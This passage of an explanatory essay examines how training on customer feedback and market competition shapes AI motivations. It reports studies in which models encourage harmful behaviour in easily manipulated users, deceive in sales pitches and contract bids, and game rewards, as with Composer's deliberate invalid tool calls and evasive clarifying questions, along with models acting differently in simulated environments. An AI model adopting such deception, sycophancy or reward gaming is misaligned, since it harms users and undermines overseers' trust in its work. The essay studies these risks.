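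Most real users presumably wouldn't reward such encouragement. But when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A serious drawback of fine-grained customer feedback is that it can produce a model that serves nearly everyone well but harms the few who are easiest to manipulate. If everyone has to use the same version of a product, a 2% minority has little influence over it. But the formula for sycophancy applies to each prompt separately, so the 98% of users who reward good advice correct the model's behaviour mostly in their own conversations, and much less in those of the other 2%.

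Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Safety training didn't reliably fix the problem either. Even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets, the harmful behaviour mostly remained, while the test scores improved. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

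### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025) added competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The simpler of two methods used gradient descent to train the model to imitate the version most of them preferred. The other also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

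El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new material. An AI judge checked the messages for harmful content such as false claims. These are the results for the method that included people's thoughts:

| Task | Model | Wins against the original | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
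| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model became more popular and less truthful, even though it was instructed to stick to the facts. It also used more populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the social media posts. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers judged only the pitches, so an invented detail could help a pitch without much risk.

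The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. Qwen produced about four more misleading sales pitches per thousand, with almost no gain in sales. That suggests some of the change may come from further training itself rather than competitive success. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so models don't always have to deceive an audience to please it.

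El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Its advantage therefore wasn't limited to simulated customers, but this doesn't show that people preferred its descriptions because of the false claims.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied competition between AI agents without changing any weights. The agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

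When the original instructions didn't mention deception, rewriting them raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48% and the share of its turns that contained deception from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more often and deceived more. GPT-5 had made at least one false claim in 94% of its sessions before it rewrote anything, so competition increased deception that was already common.

Agents instructed to favour honesty could also win. With those instructions, Gemini won every time, although an auditor, also GPT-4o, still found deception in roughly 40% of turns. The clients never faced the consequences of hiring a contractor who couldn't do the work, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the long-term effects of reputation. Real customers would probably punish some of these lies eventually.

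Such a change would reach the weights only if a company trained on what the agents did, for instance by having the next model imitate the winning bids. El and Zou's models learned in much the same way.

### A product that learns every few hours

By March 2026, Cursor had extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that in each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' work, turns the customers' reactions into rewards and calculates an adjustment to every weight. If the new version passes Cursor's tests, customers receive it. Each round takes about five hours.

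In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is probably a better measure of helpfulness than a thumbs-up, since a programmer may delete code that looked good at first.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

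Cursor's researchers describe the broken requests as deliberate. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the model found the easiest way to avoid a penalty. The mathematics of training supports this, because the probabilities of a model's possible actions must add up to 1, so penalising valid attempts that fail makes the alternatives more likely. Broken requests can become common this way without ever earning a reward, and without the model planning to avoid punishment. They therefore fit a mixture of narrow drives at least as well as they fit a fitness-seeker.

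Composer later began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling, so the company changed the reward. Its researchers say the rate would otherwise have dropped sharply.

They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the code than on a benchmark, because those users need code that works. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks there. Training on real work also removes that difference between training and use. But Cursor's staff, rather than its customers, diagnosed both of Composer's tricks and then changed the reward.

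### Pleasing customers and helping them

Customer reactions used as training data give the market a much finer influence on a model's internal computation than purchases do. A defender of the commercial argument could conclude that this supplies what the argument was missing. On this view, if customers reward good work, gradient descent will strengthen whatever produces it, and competition will push companies to collect better feedback.

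Training on customer reactions works best when customers can judge the result soon. Cursor's Composer model usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That may discourage code that fails immediately, but it can't penalise a security flaw that someone discovers two years later. Cursor expects customers to react less often as tasks become longer, but to judge complete results when they do. Those judgements should help, but they will still leave out anything the customer never checks.

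Training on customer reactions rewards what customers approve of, even when something else would help them more. Suppose the ratings-driven coding assistant exploits a flaw in a test to pass it, and the customer sees that all the tests pass and clicks thumbs-up. Training will strengthen the patterns that produced the trick. If the task-driven assistant reports the faulty test and the customer is disappointed, training may weaken its honesty. More feedback of this kind makes the problem worse.

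If the scheming assistant gives the same answers as the task-driven one, customers react to both in the same way, so finer feedback doesn't help distinguish them.

None of these experiments shows that training on approval produces a model that wants approval. Cursor's researchers presume that Tab learns an internal estimate of whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. A model that wants high ratings needs such an estimate, but a model that wants to help could use it too. When Williams and colleagues had their therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect what drove the answers.

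Customer feedback favours fitness-seeking motivations at least as much as helpful ones, and more when customers are easy to please without being helped. How often that happens varies between products. A programmer whose code keeps breaking will soon complain, but someone who enjoys being agreed with may never complain.

### Revenue and the survival of training methods

Customers also influence training more slowly, through revenue. A company that earns more can pay for more researchers and larger training runs, and has a reason to keep the methods behind its successful products. A company that loses its customers may have to abandon its methods, whether or not they produced good motivations in its models.

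Meta's tests show a small version of this process. Meta trained two models from the same starting point and data but with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and gave them to different groups of users. The model trained with an algorithm called GRPO had 1.52% higher engagement, measured by how many people used the product, and Meta adopted that algorithm. Users had helped choose the training method without knowing it. GitHub similarly judged a new code-completion model partly by its 12% higher acceptance rate, according to *The road to better completions*.

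Selection of training methods by revenue can affect models' motivations if a method reliably produces some motivations rather than others. Nobody has to understand the link, just as nobody in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market had to understand why cheap prompts gave wrong answers. But this selection is much slower than training on customer reactions. At five hours a round, Cursor could update Composer about 430 times in three months, while a rival that releases a model every three months would learn from its sales only once. Revenue also depends on prices, partnerships and brand, and investors can keep a company going while it loses money. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly revenue selects among training methods.

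Market selection can still reinforce training on customers' reactions. If such training raises revenue, companies that do it will tend to grow, and others will copy them. Careful companies that resist may be at a disadvantage. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception even when A/B tests look good. That means sometimes giving up a version that customers prefer in the short run, and a competitor without such a rule could release a similar one.
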